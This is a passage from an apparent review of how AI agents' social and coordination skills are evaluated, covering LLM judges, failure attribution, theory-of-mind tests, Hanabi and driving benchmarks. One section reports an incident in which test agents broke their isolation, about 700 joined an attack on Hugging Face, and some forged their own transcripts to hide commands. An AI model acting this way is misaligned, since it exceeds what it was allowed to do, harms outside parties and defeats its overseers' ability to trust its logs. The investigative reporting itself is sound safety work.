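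Researchers also change judges over time. *Towards Communication-Efficient Social Intelligence in Language Agents* (Gong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) scored SOTOPIA conversations with DeepSeek-v4-pro. Its small starting model, Qwen3.5-4B, averaged 4.33 for goals, while GPT-3.5 had averaged 6.45 in the original SOTOPIA study. The two studies used different judges and conversation partners, so the gap doesn't show that GPT-3.5 was more socially competent.

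Checking one model judge against others helps only a little. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) used GPT-5.1 to grade models' explanations of why teams of agents had failed, then repeated the grading with GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The ranking of the models hardly changed, but different judges can make the same mistakes. An evaluator therefore still needs human labels for a sample of transcripts. The evaluator can also use these labels to correct a judge's average score statistically.

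### A judge that joins the family

However well a judge reads a recording, it can't grade an event that never happened. In *Online Agent-as-a-Judge*, Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026), who work for the video game company Krafton, measured how much this matters by comparing two judges that read recordings with one that took part in the interaction. Their setting is a life simulation in which a family of five shares a home.

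People wrote 32 criteria for how the characters should behave. One is that a character asked for a coffee should fetch it or give a reason for refusing. Others concern a child's risky request, a schedule clash, or a broken promise. Three kinds of agent controlled the characters: a program that picked actions at random, a language model working from a single prompt, and an agent that kept memories and made plans. Each kind ran three times with different random seeds, which gave 32 × 3 × 3 = 288 cases.

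All three judges used GPT-5.4-mini and the same rules for answering "pass", "fail" or "insufficient". The first read a recorded session in one go. The second could search the recording and reread events. The third played a member of the family. It could look up the other characters' relationships and memories, but could take only the actions available to any character. Its own behaviour didn't count as evidence. To test the coffee criterion, it asked for a coffee and watched what happened.

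The table shows how often each judge reached a verdict of pass or fail, and how often its answer matched a human label.

| | Reads the recording | Searches the recording | Takes part |
|---|---|---|---|
| All criteria: verdict reached | 56% | 54% | 92% |
| All criteria: matches human label | 33% | 40% | 70% |
| Conflict and norm violation: verdict reached | 19% | 22% | 100% |
| Conflict and norm violation: matches human label | 17% | 17% | 96% |
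| Emotional support: verdict reached | 44% | 58% | 89% |
| Emotional support: matches human label | 45% | 55% | 82% |
| Household coordination: verdict reached | 70% | 69% | 100% |
| Household coordination: matches human label | 26% | 52% | 76% |
| Memory: verdict reached | 52% | 44% | 85% |
| Memory: matches human label | 0% | 14% | 33% |

The simulated families seldom quarrelled when left to themselves, so the recordings contained few insults or broken promises, and search tools barely helped with judging conflict. The judge that took part in the interactions introduced such incidents itself. Meals and household requests came up without prompting, so the other two judges could reach a verdict on coordination much more often than on conflict. All three judges did badly on memory, where the evidence was scattered over long histories.

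The agreement figures are harder to interpret because Ryu and colleagues counted "insufficient" as wrong whenever the human label was pass or fail. A judge was therefore marked wrong for correctly reporting that its recording contained no quarrel. Their totals allow a rough correction. People labelled 258 of the 288 cases as pass or fail. The searching judge's verdicts on these cases matched the human labels between 67 and 83 percent of the time, compared with 70 to 77 percent for the participating judge. These are ranges because some verdicts may have been on the 30 cases without such a label. The searching judge may have been about as accurate as the participating one when it had something to judge, although it may also have had easier cases. The judge that read each recording in one go was right in 53 to 65 percent of its verdicts, and it identified only 12 of the 144 failures.

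The participating judge identified 87 of those failures. It withheld a verdict in only about 23 cases overall, so it must have passed more than 30 performances that people had failed. A developer who relied on it would often be wrongly reassured.

Ryu and colleagues don't say who the human labellers were or which sessions they watched. If the labellers watched the sessions that the participating judge had joined, the other two judges were scored on events missing from their own recordings. The samples are also small. Conflict and norm violation has three criteria and therefore 27 cases, all from one family, and repeated runs of the same agent are not fully independent.

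A judge that takes part can also give away the answer. Suppose it is testing whether an adult in the family will protect a child called Minjun. If it warns Minjun that the knife he is reaching for is dangerous, it has already protected him itself. It can instead tell the adult that Minjun is reaching for the knife, which leaves the adult to decide what to do. Ryu and colleagues used a separate model call to screen each probe and reject the leading ones.

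Even when a judge provokes a quarrel fairly, the test only shows how the character copes with it. To learn how often the character starts quarrels, an evaluator needs sessions in which no judge is trying to provoke it. Ordinary recordings are well suited to this.

### Finding where an interaction went wrong

Recordings can also help developers work out why a team of agents failed. In 2025, researchers at UC Berkeley published the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy, or MAST, which lists 14 ways such teams go wrong. These fall into three groups: flaws in the system's design, misalignment between agents, and poor checking of results. Expert annotators first identified the failures by studying 150 tasks on five frameworks (software systems for running teams of agents), according to the review *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025). *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) reports that the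 collection has since grown to 1,642 records from seven frameworks, labelled by a language model.

Misalignment between agents is closest to a lack of social competence. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) lists examples such as acting on an ambiguous request without asking what it means, or ignoring another agent's feedback. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a subtler case, in which agents were forecasting together and peer criticism suppressed one agent's correct minority view. That case clearly fitted a MAST category. In another, the agents moved toward the midpoint of their estimates to reach consensus, which didn't match any single category. A reader working from a fixed list could easily overlook such behaviour.

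Counting failures doesn't establish what caused them. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) built its taxonomy only from conversations that ended in a wrong answer. Suppose agents ignored another agent's message in 30 percent of those conversations. A reader would have to check successful conversations to learn whether this was less common there. If it also happened in 30 percent of them, it wouldn't explain the failures.

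To fix a team of agents, a developer needs to know which agent made the decisive mistake and when. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) defines the failing step as the earliest one whose error caused the failure. Step accuracy measures how often a judge finds that step, and agent accuracy measures how often the step it picks belongs to the right agent. If Jonas's assistant sent ten messages and the third was faulty, a judge that picked any of the ten would get the agent right, but it would have to pick the third to get the step right.

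Researchers often test judges on Who&When, a collection of 184 failed runs that human experts labelled by discussing them until they agreed (*From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs*, 2026). In October 2026, *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* reported that every method it compared was still markedly worse at finding the step that caused a failure than at finding the agent responsible. A developer can therefore trust a judge more about which agent to investigate than about which message to fix.

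Sometimes there is no single right answer about which step caused a failure. Suppose Jonas is travelling on Tuesday. His assistant says only that Tuesday "might be tricky", Ines's assistant proposes Tuesday anyway, and Ruth's assistant books it. One reader might blame the vague warning, and another might blame Ines's assistant for not asking what it meant. *DeFA* (2026) notes that some runs in a newer collection, Who&When Pro, have several acceptable answers. It also reports how often judges come within one step of the labelled mistake, and how often within three.

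The causes of the failures in Who&When Pro are known because they were planted, so nobody had to infer them from the record. *ReCast* (2026) describes the method, which was to insert an error into a successful run and keep the run only if the team then failed. This produced 12,326 failures. The method requires intervening in the runs, however, and a judge that is good at spotting planted errors may be worse at spotting the ones agents make by themselves.

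### Rare events that nobody would stage

Records of past interactions can reveal behaviour that is too dangerous to stage or too unexpected for any evaluator to write a test for. In July 2026, OpenAI ran a test of hacking skills with tens of thousands of AI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of these joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two employees of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying the records. They had more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' private reasoning.

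For *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), METR traced messages to the agents that wrote and read them, and worked out how the group had organised itself. One agent set up the main message board, and another that arrived later handed out hundreds of assignments. Nine of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work from this coordinator, directly or through others. The agents' reasoning suggested that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how their test was scored, rather than to steal the answers. At least one agent called the plan malicious and decided not to take part, according to reasoning quoted in a LessWrong discussion of the investigation, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*.

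How OpenAI selected the transcripts limits what we can conclude from them. It chose the first 285 or so by searching for signs of the intrusion, so the share of attackers among them didn't measure how common it was to join the intrusion. It later supplied 1,196 transcripts, overlapping with the first set, from agents that had used the message board. This second set is a much better basis for describing that group, but it leaves out agents that never found the board. We therefore can't use the figure of 700 out of 1,200 to estimate how likely an agent in the original test was to attack a company.

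The records also had gaps. METR traced a random sample of 100 messages and concluded that it had a bit over 90 percent of the agents' activity on the board. Some agents had experimented with falsifying their own transcripts, so that the log showed a different command from the one they had run. Around 7 percent of the transcripts contained such forgeries. Those METR found were all small and obvious, but it couldn't rule out that an agent had succeeded in altering its logs. It also couldn't rule out edits to the message board, because agents had gained administrator access to the system hosting it before OpenAI made the copy.

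No team could read this much text in six days, so the investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had also supplied about 5 percent of the agents involved. It missed a large amount of data for an early chart and invented differences between two sets of transcripts. It also tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about. One agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code under a harmless description, and the AI reader's summary didn't make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators asked for a second review, another AI reader suggested that the first might have made the behaviour sound too concerning, since the other agents on the board had approved it. Three years after SOTOPIA, a much stronger model was still too lenient about broken rules. METR didn't catch its AI readers lying, but it wasn't confident that it would have noticed.

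The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists questions METR wants future investigators to answer, including whether an agent would have been willing to do something even worse under different circumstances. Investigators can look for hints in the agent's recorded reasoning, but to find out how it would act, they would have to run it again under those circumstances, in a setting where it could do no harm.

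## Do answers to written social questions predict behaviour with partners?

The easiest way to find out how an agent would act in a situation missing from its records is to describe the situation and ask. The answers help us judge social competence only if they at least partly predict what the agent would do with a partner who responds.

### What a correct answer establishes

Many written tests measure theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe, want and intend. A typical item describes someone whose information is out of date:

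> On Monday, Jonas tells Ruth that Thursday's meeting is in room 4. On Wednesday he moves it to room 9, but Ruth is travelling and nobody tells her. Which room will Ruth go to?

The correct answer is room 4. A model that gives it may have kept what Ruth knows separate from the other facts in the story, or it may have learned from many similar stories that the old location is usually the right answer. Changing a detail can help distinguish these two explanations. If Ruth reads about the move on her phone, the answer becomes room 9, but a model that relies on the usual pattern will still choose room 4. Tomer Ullman found in 2023 that the language models of the time failed on trivially altered items, according to *A formal definition and meta-model for a machine theory of mind* (2026).

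Even a model that gets both versions right has been told that Ruth is missing information, and the question draws its attention to that. At work, Ines's assistant would have to notice for itself that Ruth wasn't copied in on the email, and then message her in time.

Tests of social commonsense contain questions about everyday situations, such as how a colleague would feel after being interrupted. In other tests, the model must supply the next line of a dialogue, identify which norm applies, or choose which offer to make.

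Even in a fully written test, models can correctly identify what a person knows but fail to use that to predict what the person will do. In one story from SimpleToM, a collection of short stories by Yuling Gu and colleagues, Mary picks up a can of crisps and walks to the till. The crisps are mouldy, but she can't see this. Most of the models tested in 2024 correctly answered that she didn't know about the mould, but they often failed to predict that she would pay, and did even worse at judging whether paying was reasonable.

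### Predicting a partner and adapting to one

Psychologists usually assume that a person who can predict someone's behaviour will use the prediction. Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, argue that evaluators can't assume this of language models. They distinguish literal theory of mind, the ability to predict what others will do, from functional theory of mind, the ability to adapt to them. They measure the second by the agent's regret over all the rounds it plays with its actual partner:

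regret = Σ_t (r*_t − r_t)

Here r_t is what the agent earns in round t, and r*_t is what the best response would have earned. In the simplest experiment, each model played 100 rounds of rock-paper-scissors with a partner that always made the same move. A win added 1 point and a defeat subtracted 1. The researchers also had each model predict the partner's moves, and calculated how many points it would have lost by acting on those predictions.

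| Player | Moves predicted correctly | Regret per round | Regret if it had used its predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple learning program | 97.4% | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| Llama 2 70B | 96.8% | 0.97 | 0.05 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 96.7% | 0.54 | 0.05 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled, 32B) | 63.7% | 0.07 | 0.54 |

A player that picks moves at random has an average regret of 1, so Llama 2 did hardly better than chance despite correctly predicting nearly every move. Random play is safe against an unknown opponent, but paper is the better choice against one that has played rock for dozens of rounds. Even when the prompt stated the partner's actual next move, Llama 3 70B still had a regret of 0.24 per round.

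These older models' high prediction scores depended on how the researchers asked. Mixtral was right 96.7 percent of the time when it only had to continue a list of moves, 59.6 percent when it was asked for a prediction in question-and-answer form, and 33.5 percent, no better than guessing, when it was told to reason first. So some of the apparent knowledge may have been skill at continuing repetitive text.

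The DeepSeek model, an early reasoning model, reversed the pattern by playing almost perfectly but predicting poorly. A wrong answer therefore doesn't prove that an agent will behave badly. Riemer and colleagues point out that an agent can adapt to a partner without an explicit model of that partner's mind. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, it might simply learn that paper keeps winning.

The same model did much worse in two of three games when its partner's moves depended on its own, as in tit for tat. In the prisoner's dilemma, it predicted 88.9 percent of the partner's moves but had a regret of 4.79 per round, compared with 0.25 for the simple learning program. It did well only in the game where the two players want to coordinate but prefer different outcomes.

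Written questions and live play have also revealed the same weakness in models. LLM-Coordination, which Saaket Agashe and colleagues first released in 2023, combines live play in four cooperative games with 198 multiple-choice questions about them. Models played well where the best move depended mainly on the visible state of the game, but struggled where they had to consider what a partner believed. Their answers to questions about partners' beliefs and joint planning also left much room for improvement. *ToMAS* (2026) cites a similar gap in earlier research, where models scored above 80 percent on understanding a coordination task but below 40 percent on questions about a partner's knowledge.

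### Belief questions and actions in the same task

*EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compared answers and actions in a setting closer to everyday cooperation. Its agents share a simulated house, but each has private information, can send only a limited number of messages, and can't enter some rooms. One agent may need to open a fridge and tell a teammate in another room that it is open. A run succeeds if the objects end up in the required state. Afterwards, each agent answers questions about what the others know, such as whether a teammate thinks the fridge is open.

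To exclude tasks that were physically too hard, the researchers kept only tasks that agents could complete when everyone had all the information. The table shows average scores for single attempts, in percent.

| Model | Standard: belief questions | Standard: tasks | Hard: belief questions | Hard: tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-Pro | 27.5 | 39.2 | 63.3 | 6.7 |
| Gemini-Flash | 27.5 | 42.5 | 42.5 | 4.2 |
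| GPT-5.4 | 17.5 | 17.5 | 44.2 | 3.3 |
| o3 | 34.2 | 12.5 | 52.5 | 5.0 |
| Kimi-K2.5* | 5.0 | 5.8 | 44.2 | 5.8 |
| GPT-5.4-mini* | 21.7 | 10.8 | 31.7 | 3.3 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2* | 0.0 | 2.5 | 36.7 | 8.3 |

\* Some attempts were missing and counted as failures.

Juneja and colleagues emphasise that models scored 45.0 percent on belief questions but 0.0 percent on tasks in the hard set. The first figure is an average over single attempts, while the second counts a task only if a model completed it in all three attempts. On single attempts, the models completed about 5 percent of the hard tasks. If three correct attempts are required for both measures, the scores are roughly 16 percent on belief questions and zero on tasks.

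The gap is still wide, but part of it comes from how the researchers built the hard set. They generated new tasks from examples, 90 percent of which current models had failed, compared with 80 percent for the standard set. On the standard tasks, average scores were almost the same for answering (19.1 percent) and acting (18.7 percent), and both Gemini models scored higher on acting.

Belief scores also predicted poorly which model would act best. Across all seven models on the standard set, the rank correlation between belief scores and task completion is 0.70, but much of it comes from the three models with missing attempts, since a missing attempt lowers both scores. Among the four models with complete results, o3 scored highest on belief questions and lowest on task completion.

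The researchers read 40 failed runs and attributed 37 to poor handling of who knew what. In one run, the only agent that knew which table to use wrote first to a teammate it couldn't reach, then sent an irrelevant fact to one it could. Other agents sent a crucial fact only after their partner had acted on a wrong guess. Such behaviour could have several causes. ToMAS notes that capable models sometimes coordinate poorly even when they lose nothing by helping, which suggests an unwillingness to help rather than a lack of understanding.

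Xu and colleagues tested 12 image-and-text models as sellers in a simulated clothing shop and as participants in group discussions. Before each action, they asked the model what it thought its partners felt and wanted. The partners were AI agents with stored emotions and intentions, so the researchers could check the model's answers against that record.

In the shop, Claude Opus 4.6 was the worst at reading emotions, with 41 percent correct, but it sold something to 62.5 percent of customers, more than any other model. Qwen3-VL-32B-Thinking read 64 percent of emotions correctly and sold to only 22 percent of customers. Across the 12 models, skill at reading emotions had a rank correlation of −0.55 with success in the shop and 0.44 with success in the discussions. For skill at reading intentions, the correlations were 0.47 and 0.59. Twelve models are too few to establish relationships of this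 size, but reading intentions seems a more promising predictor of success than reading emotions.

Sales figures are an incomplete measure of social competence, since an agent can also sell clothes by pressuring customers. But some failures were clear. One model correctly recognised that a customer was sad and wanted practical clothing, then recommended something unsuitable, which frustrated her further. When several customers were in the shop, an agent sometimes waited outside one customer's fitting room while other customers gave up and left.

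### Branching scripts and real conversations

An evaluator can get closer to behaviour without a live partner by writing a story that branches with each choice. For *SOCIALEVAL*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2025) had screenwriters create 153 such stories. The model plays the main character and usually chooses between two or three lines at each turning point. An average story has nine or ten possible paths, of which one or two reach the character's goal. The researchers also wrote 2,493 questions that ask which line shows a particular ability, such as persuasion.

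On the Chinese version, DeepSeek-R1 answered 77.6 percent of the ability questions correctly, close to the 80.2 percent average of 20 graduate students. But it reached the character's goal in 47.1 percent of the stories, while the students averaged 61.8 percent. Models tended to choose friendly lines even when these led to failure. The gap was about 11 points in stories with cooperative or helpful goals and 23 points in those about competition or harming others. A model that refuses to manipulate someone loses marks in the harmful stories, although refusing may be the more competent choice.

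Fixed options also limit what a model can do. To check how much this mattered, Chen and colleagues asked five models to write the next line themselves. For the Chinese stories, 67 percent of the new lines resembled one of the available options, and in those cases the model chose the similar option 81 percent of the time. A model's own line therefore matched its choice only about 54 percent of the time, although the researchers concluded that multiple choice reflects what models would write. If the 54 percent rate held independently at five turning points, a model's lines and choices would follow the same path in fewer than one story in twenty.

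*SI-Bench* (Huang, Zhao and Gao, 2025) uses 312 real conversations from a Chinese social app instead of invented stories. Each ends with a difficult message, such as a sarcastic remark or a test of commitment. The model explains the other person's motives and feelings, then writes a reply, and three annotators score both out of 10.

Gemini 2.5 Pro scored higher than the study's human expert for identifying motives (8.04 to 5.68) but lower for its reply (5.94 to 6.40). The comparison is limited because the study had only one expert, who wrote shorter explanations than the models in a test that rewarded depth. To earn top marks, a reply also had to take control of the conversation, which a modest or patient person might choose not to do.

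Models that showed better understanding generally wrote better replies. The two scores just described have a rank correlation of 0.76 across the eight models. But Doubao-1.5-Pro-Character, which scored only 2.63 for motives, wrote better replies than Qwen-2.5-Max, which scored 5.20. Asking for an explanation first did not improve the replies. For all eight models and the expert, annotators preferred the direct reply more often than the one written after an explanation. Nobody answered any of these replies, so the study measured how good they looked to annotators, not what they would have achieved.

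### When people state their choices in advance

Experimental economists have compared people's stated and actual choices for decades. In one game, a player proposes how to divide 10 euros, and a second player accepts or rejects the offer. If the second player rejects it, both get nothing. The economist can record the second player's response to a real offer. With the strategy method, the second player instead says in advance whether they would accept each possible offer, and the players are paid according to the choice that matches the actual offer.

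The economist therefore learns what each player would do about a selfish offer even if nobody makes one.

In a 2011 survey, Jordi Brandts and Gary Charness found 29 comparisons of the strategy method with ordinary play. Sixteen showed no difference, four showed a difference, and nine had mixed results. People punished others less when they stated their choices in advance than when they responded to something that had happened. But every change to an experiment that affected behaviour under the strategy method also affected it in ordinary play. The method therefore seems a better guide to whether a change affects behaviour than to how much people will punish each other.

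The parallel gives only limited support to written tests of AI agents. Under the strategy method, people's answers are binding and determine their pay, but a model's written answer that it would warn Ruth doesn't bind it to do so.

### Would better questions close the gap?

Harder questions can expose weak theory of mind. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a test on which GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-70B scored only slightly above chance. But harder questions about beliefs still measure knowledge, and the studies above found agents that had the relevant knowledge and didn't use it.

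A better approach is to give the agent what it would see during a real interaction, including its instructions, tools and memory, and have it act. If the match is exact, the response is a sample of the agent's policy at that moment. For example, an evaluator could stop a recorded conversation just after Ruth refuses a slot and see what Ines's assistant does next. This removes the difference between describing an action and taking it, provided the agent doesn't behave differently because it recognises a test.

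The remaining problem is the number of possible moments. In a ten-round prisoner's dilemma, an agent that always makes the same choice after the same history can face 1,023 different sequences of earlier moves by its partner, counting the empty one before round 1. Testing all of them would reveal its whole strategy. In a conversation, the partner can say anything, so the evaluator has to choose which moments to test and may miss the ones that the agent's own behaviour would lead to.

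Written items also tend to describe people more clearly than people describe themselves. *Social Veil* (Xuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) made one character in a live conversation vague, upset, or culturally different from its partner. With a vague character, GPT-4o-mini's score for mutual understanding fell from 4.56 to 1.76 out of 5. Telling models to ask clarifying questions and check their understanding helped only a little. The study used small models, and the difficult character's instructions included ways to block understanding, such as withholding confirmation, so even a person might have struggled. Still, knowing that one should ask for clarification doesn't guarantee a useful answer from someone who is upset.

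Fixed items are most useful for finding, before a live test, which necessary skills an agent lacks. In the group discussions that Xu and colleagues ran, Claude Sonnet 4.6 correctly identified where others were looking only 33 percent of the time, and it once mistook a glance between two other people for one directed at it. A set of still images could reveal that weakness quickly and cheaply. A low score is better treated as a reason to investigate than as proof of incompetence, because some agents act well despite poor answers.

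Sometimes the user needs only an answer. If Ines wants an agent only to predict how Ruth will react to a proposal, and plans to write the message herself, a written test of prediction measures the skill she will rely on.

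## Does matching recorded play predict good coordination?

Recordings of people at work or at play can also be used to test an agent. An evaluator shows the agent the situation before each recorded move and checks whether it would have done what the person did. One might expect an agent that matches people closely to work well with them too. Researchers who study the card game Hanabi and self-driving cars have tested this by scoring the same agents on how closely they match recorded moves and how well they work with others.

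### Hanabi and its human proxies

Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players can see everyone's cards except their own. They build five stacks, one for each colour, in order from 1 to 5, and earn a point for each card they add, up to 25. On each turn, a player plays a card, discards one, or spends a hint token to tell a partner which of the partner's cards have a certain colour or number. In the version that researchers use, three wrongly played cards end the game with a score of 0.

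Hints carry little information, so players rely on conventions. If Jonas tells Ruth that one of her cards is red, he may mean that she should play it, or that she shouldn't throw it away. Either reading works if both players share it.

Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, set up a contest in which an agent predicts people's moves in games it hasn't seen and also plays 1,000 games with human proxies. Entrants can learn from 1,858 two-player games and 1,221 three-player games. The organisers keep the proxies on their own server, so nobody can train an agent against them beforehand.

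The proxies learned from far more data, 101,096 two-player games and 46,525 three-player games from the website hanab.live, where players combine techniques from a shared collection of conventions. Training began with behavioural cloning, which means imitating recorded play. A neural network received everything a player had seen up to some point in a game and learned to give a high probability to the player's next move.

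The network then practised in self-play through reinforcement learning, which makes actions more likely if they lead to higher scores. To keep it from developing private conventions, Dizdarević and colleagues added a penalty for drifting away from the imitation. The network minimises

(1 − λ) · L_game + λ · D

where L_game falls as the network earns more points, and λ, a number between 0 and 1, sets the strength of the penalty. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the imitation and the proxy. For a given situation,

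D = Σ_a π_clone(a) · ln( π_clone(a) / π_proxy(a) )

where the sum runs over the possible moves a. D is zero if the two give every move the same probability, and it becomes large if the proxy hardly ever makes a move that the imitation makes often. Without the penalty, practice produced agents that played weakly, couldn't coordinate with people's conventions, or both.

The second stage of training made the two-player proxies better at playing with copies of themselves but slightly worse at predicting people's moves. Their average scores rose by 3 and 4 points, to 22.6 and 23.0, and the share of games ending with a score of 0 fell from 11 and 18 percent to 0.1 percent or less. Their prediction accuracy fell by 3 and 8 percentage points, to 63 percent in both cases.

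Dizdarević and colleagues tested whether the proxies still played like people. In unseen two-player games, the person's actual move was among the proxy's top two choices 82 percent of the time and among its top four 95 percent. When a hint token was available, the proxies gave a hint on 45 and 48 percent of turns, compared with 47 percent for people. They also usually scored well when paired with the pure imitations, although some of those games failed completely.

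These checks did not include games between proxies and people, which Dizdarević and colleagues describe as the ultimate validation. Even with similar averages, a proxy could make moves that a human partner would find baffling. The proxies also represent people who know an elaborate set of conventions, so they may be poor stand-ins for people new to Hanabi.

### The best predictor was the worst player

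The contest measures prediction by cross-entropy loss:

loss = −(1/N) Σ_i ln p_i

where p_i is the probability that the agent gave to the move the person actually made, and N is the number of moves. Lower is better. An agent that spread its probability evenly over the 20 kinds of move in a two-player game would have a loss of about 3.0. The table gives the two-player results for the seven methods that have both scores.

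| Method | How the agent learns | Prediction loss | Average score with proxies | Median score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off-belief learning (OBL) | Without human games, in a way that discourages private conventions | 1.33 | 21.04 | 22 |
| Best response to imitation (BR-BC) | By practising with an imitation of human players | 10.82 | 19.41 | 20 |
| Fictitious co-play | By practising with 144 versions of self-trained agents | 3.52 | 14.01 | 16 |
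| Other-play | By self-play that rules out arbitrary conventions, such as favouring a colour | 7.81 | 13.91 | 19 |
| Imitation, then restrained practice | In the same way as the proxies, from fewer games | 0.96 | 12.76 | 15 |
| Self-play | By practising with copies of itself | 12.60 | 10.16 | 14 |
| Pure imitation | By copying recorded moves | 0.86 | 2.12 | 0 |

How well a method predicted people's moves would have been almost no help in guessing how well it played. Pure imitation predicted best but played worst, scoring 0 in at least half its games. BR-BC came second in play, although its predictions were much worse than spreading probability evenly across the moves would have been. The rank correlation between prediction and play was −0.21, counting a lower loss as better. With only seven methods, one entry can change the sign, and leaving out pure imitation gives 0.26. In the three-player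 contest, the correlation across six methods was −0.14.

Compounding errors explain much of pure imitation's failure. The released two-player games have an average score of 23.4, and none scored below 13, so they contain few examples of players recovering from a disastrous start. When an agent trained to imitate these games makes a bad move, it enters a situation that is rare in its training data. Its next move is therefore more likely to be bad, which leads to a situation even less like those in the data.

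Suppose an imitation has a small probability ε of going wrong on each of T moves. If it always recovers immediately, it makes εT bad moves per game on average. If every move after its first mistake is also bad, the average is roughly εT²/2. The released two-player games last about 65 moves, so with ε = 0.001, the averages are 0.065 and 2.1 bad moves per game. A prediction test can't be used to distinguish these cases because it returns to the human game after every move, so the agent's next choice is always in a situation that competent players reached, however bad its last choice was.

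Cross-entropy also treats the recorded move as the only right answer. If discarding an old card and hinting at Jonas's blue 2 were equally good moves for Ruth, an agent still scores worse for preferring the one she didn't choose.

The penalty depends heavily on the agent's confidence. Suppose a hesitant agent gives each of the person's moves a probability of 40 percent. Its loss is 0.92. A decisive agent gives the person's move a probability of 99 percent nine times out of ten, but one in a million the tenth time. Its loss is 1.39, even though it would make the same move as the person far more often. BR-BC's loss of 10.82 must come from many moves to which it gave almost no probability. It could still coordinate because it had learned through practice how a humanlike partner responds to its moves, which is different from learning to move as that partner would.

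Prediction was a better guide to coordination when the method stayed the same and only the amount of data grew. Dizdarević and colleagues trained some agents on the full collection as well as on the released games.

| Method | Loss, released games | Loss, full collection | Score, released games | Score, full collection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure imitation | 0.86 | about 0.48 | 2.12 | about 19.3* |
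| Imitation, then restrained practice | 0.96 | 0.54 | 12.76 | 22.76* |
| Best response to imitation | 10.82 | 5.00 | 19.41 | 22.59 |

\* In games with copies of itself. The other scores come from games with the proxies.

All three methods predicted better and played better with more data, so a developer who adds recordings and sees the loss fall has some reason to expect better play. But the loss can't be used to choose between methods. On the full collection, the best response to imitation played better than pure imitation even though its loss was more than ten times as high.

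The contest may favour some entrants. One was trained in the same way as the proxies, on games from the same community, so it may share their quirks. It came only fifth with two players, which suggests that any advantage was small. BR-BC practised with an imitation of that community's players, which may also have helped. OBL used no human games, so neither advantage can explain its first place.

DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from early 2025, was the only language model in the study. With two players, it averaged 5.43, or 9.91 when its instructions described the website's conventions. With three players, it averaged 14.62, just ahead of every other entrant, though OBL didn't compete in that setting. DeepSeek-R1 played only 100 games. It didn't do the prediction task, so its results provide no evidence about the link between prediction and play. Much stronger language models have appeared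 since, so these scores are a poor guide to how newer models would do.

### Open-loop and closed-loop driving tests

Drivers also have to coordinate, usually without speaking to each other. Suppose a recording shows a car joining a motorway as a van approaches in the lane the car is about to enter. The human driver lets the van pass and merges behind it. The planner, the software that sets the car's path, would instead merge in front.

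One way to test this choice is open-loop scoring, in which the planner receives the recorded camera images and proposes a path for the next few seconds, but gets no feedback on the results of following it. The usual measure is displacement error, the distance between the proposed path and the one the human driver took. Merging in front of the van counts as a large error even if it would have been safe.

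In replay, a simulated car follows the planner's path while a van repeats its recorded movements. In a reactive simulation, a program drives the van and can respond to the car. This difference can determine whether they crash. Suppose the car merges 20 metres ahead of the van at 20 metres per second, and the van is travelling at 25. A replayed van keeps its speed and hits the car after 4 seconds. If the van instead brakes gently, slowing by 1 metre per second each second, the gap shrinks to 7.5 metres and they don't collide.

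Driving researchers call a test "closed-loop" if the planner replans based on the results of its earlier decisions. Other road users don't have to react, so a closed-loop test isn't necessarily a live social test. For example, *DriveE2E* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) recreates 15 Beijing intersections in a simulator. The tested car steers itself through them, but all other road users repeat movements that roadside cameras recorded.

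Yu and colleagues give practical reasons for this choice. Simulating everyone's reactions would be too slow in crowded scenes. The available programs for reactive traffic can also behave erratically at busy intersections, and there is no reliable way to check that their reactions are realistic. An evaluator may therefore have to choose between recorded behaviour that doesn't respond to the tested car and simulated behaviour that responds unrealistically.

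| Type of test | Does the planner face the results of its earlier decisions? | Do other road users react? |
|---|---|---|
| Open-loop displacement scoring | No | No |
| Short replay of a single plan | No | No |
| Closed-loop replay | Yes | No |
| Closed-loop reactive simulation | Yes | Yes |

### From matching drivers to checking the consequences

Displacement error is a poor measure of driving ability. *NAVSIM* (2024) reports that about 75 percent of the scenarios in nuScenes, a widely used driving dataset, involve trivial straight driving. A simple network given only data on its own car's motion, and none about the road, achieved some of the lowest errors because it had learned that cars usually keep moving as they were.

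The nuPlan benchmark, first released in 2021, scored planners in both open and closed loop, and the two sets of scores often differed. Learned planners tended to do better at matching the recorded path, while planners built from hand-written rules drove better in simulation. In nuPlan's 2023 competition, the leading open-loop method performed poorly in closed loop.

*Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, a survey by Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026), traces part of this disagreement to compounding error. An open-loop test presents only situations that expert drivers got into, while in a closed-loop test the planner has to deal with the situations it creates. A car that drifts slightly toward the kerb may have a view of the road that no careful driver recorded. Developers have responded by adding artificial deviations to the training data, so the planner also learns to steer back.

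*NAVSIM* kept the recordings but changed what the score rewards. The planner sees a real scene once and commits to a path for four seconds. The simulated car then follows this path while all other traffic repeats its recorded movements. The score is

score = NC × DAC × (5·EP + 5·TTC + 2·C) / 12

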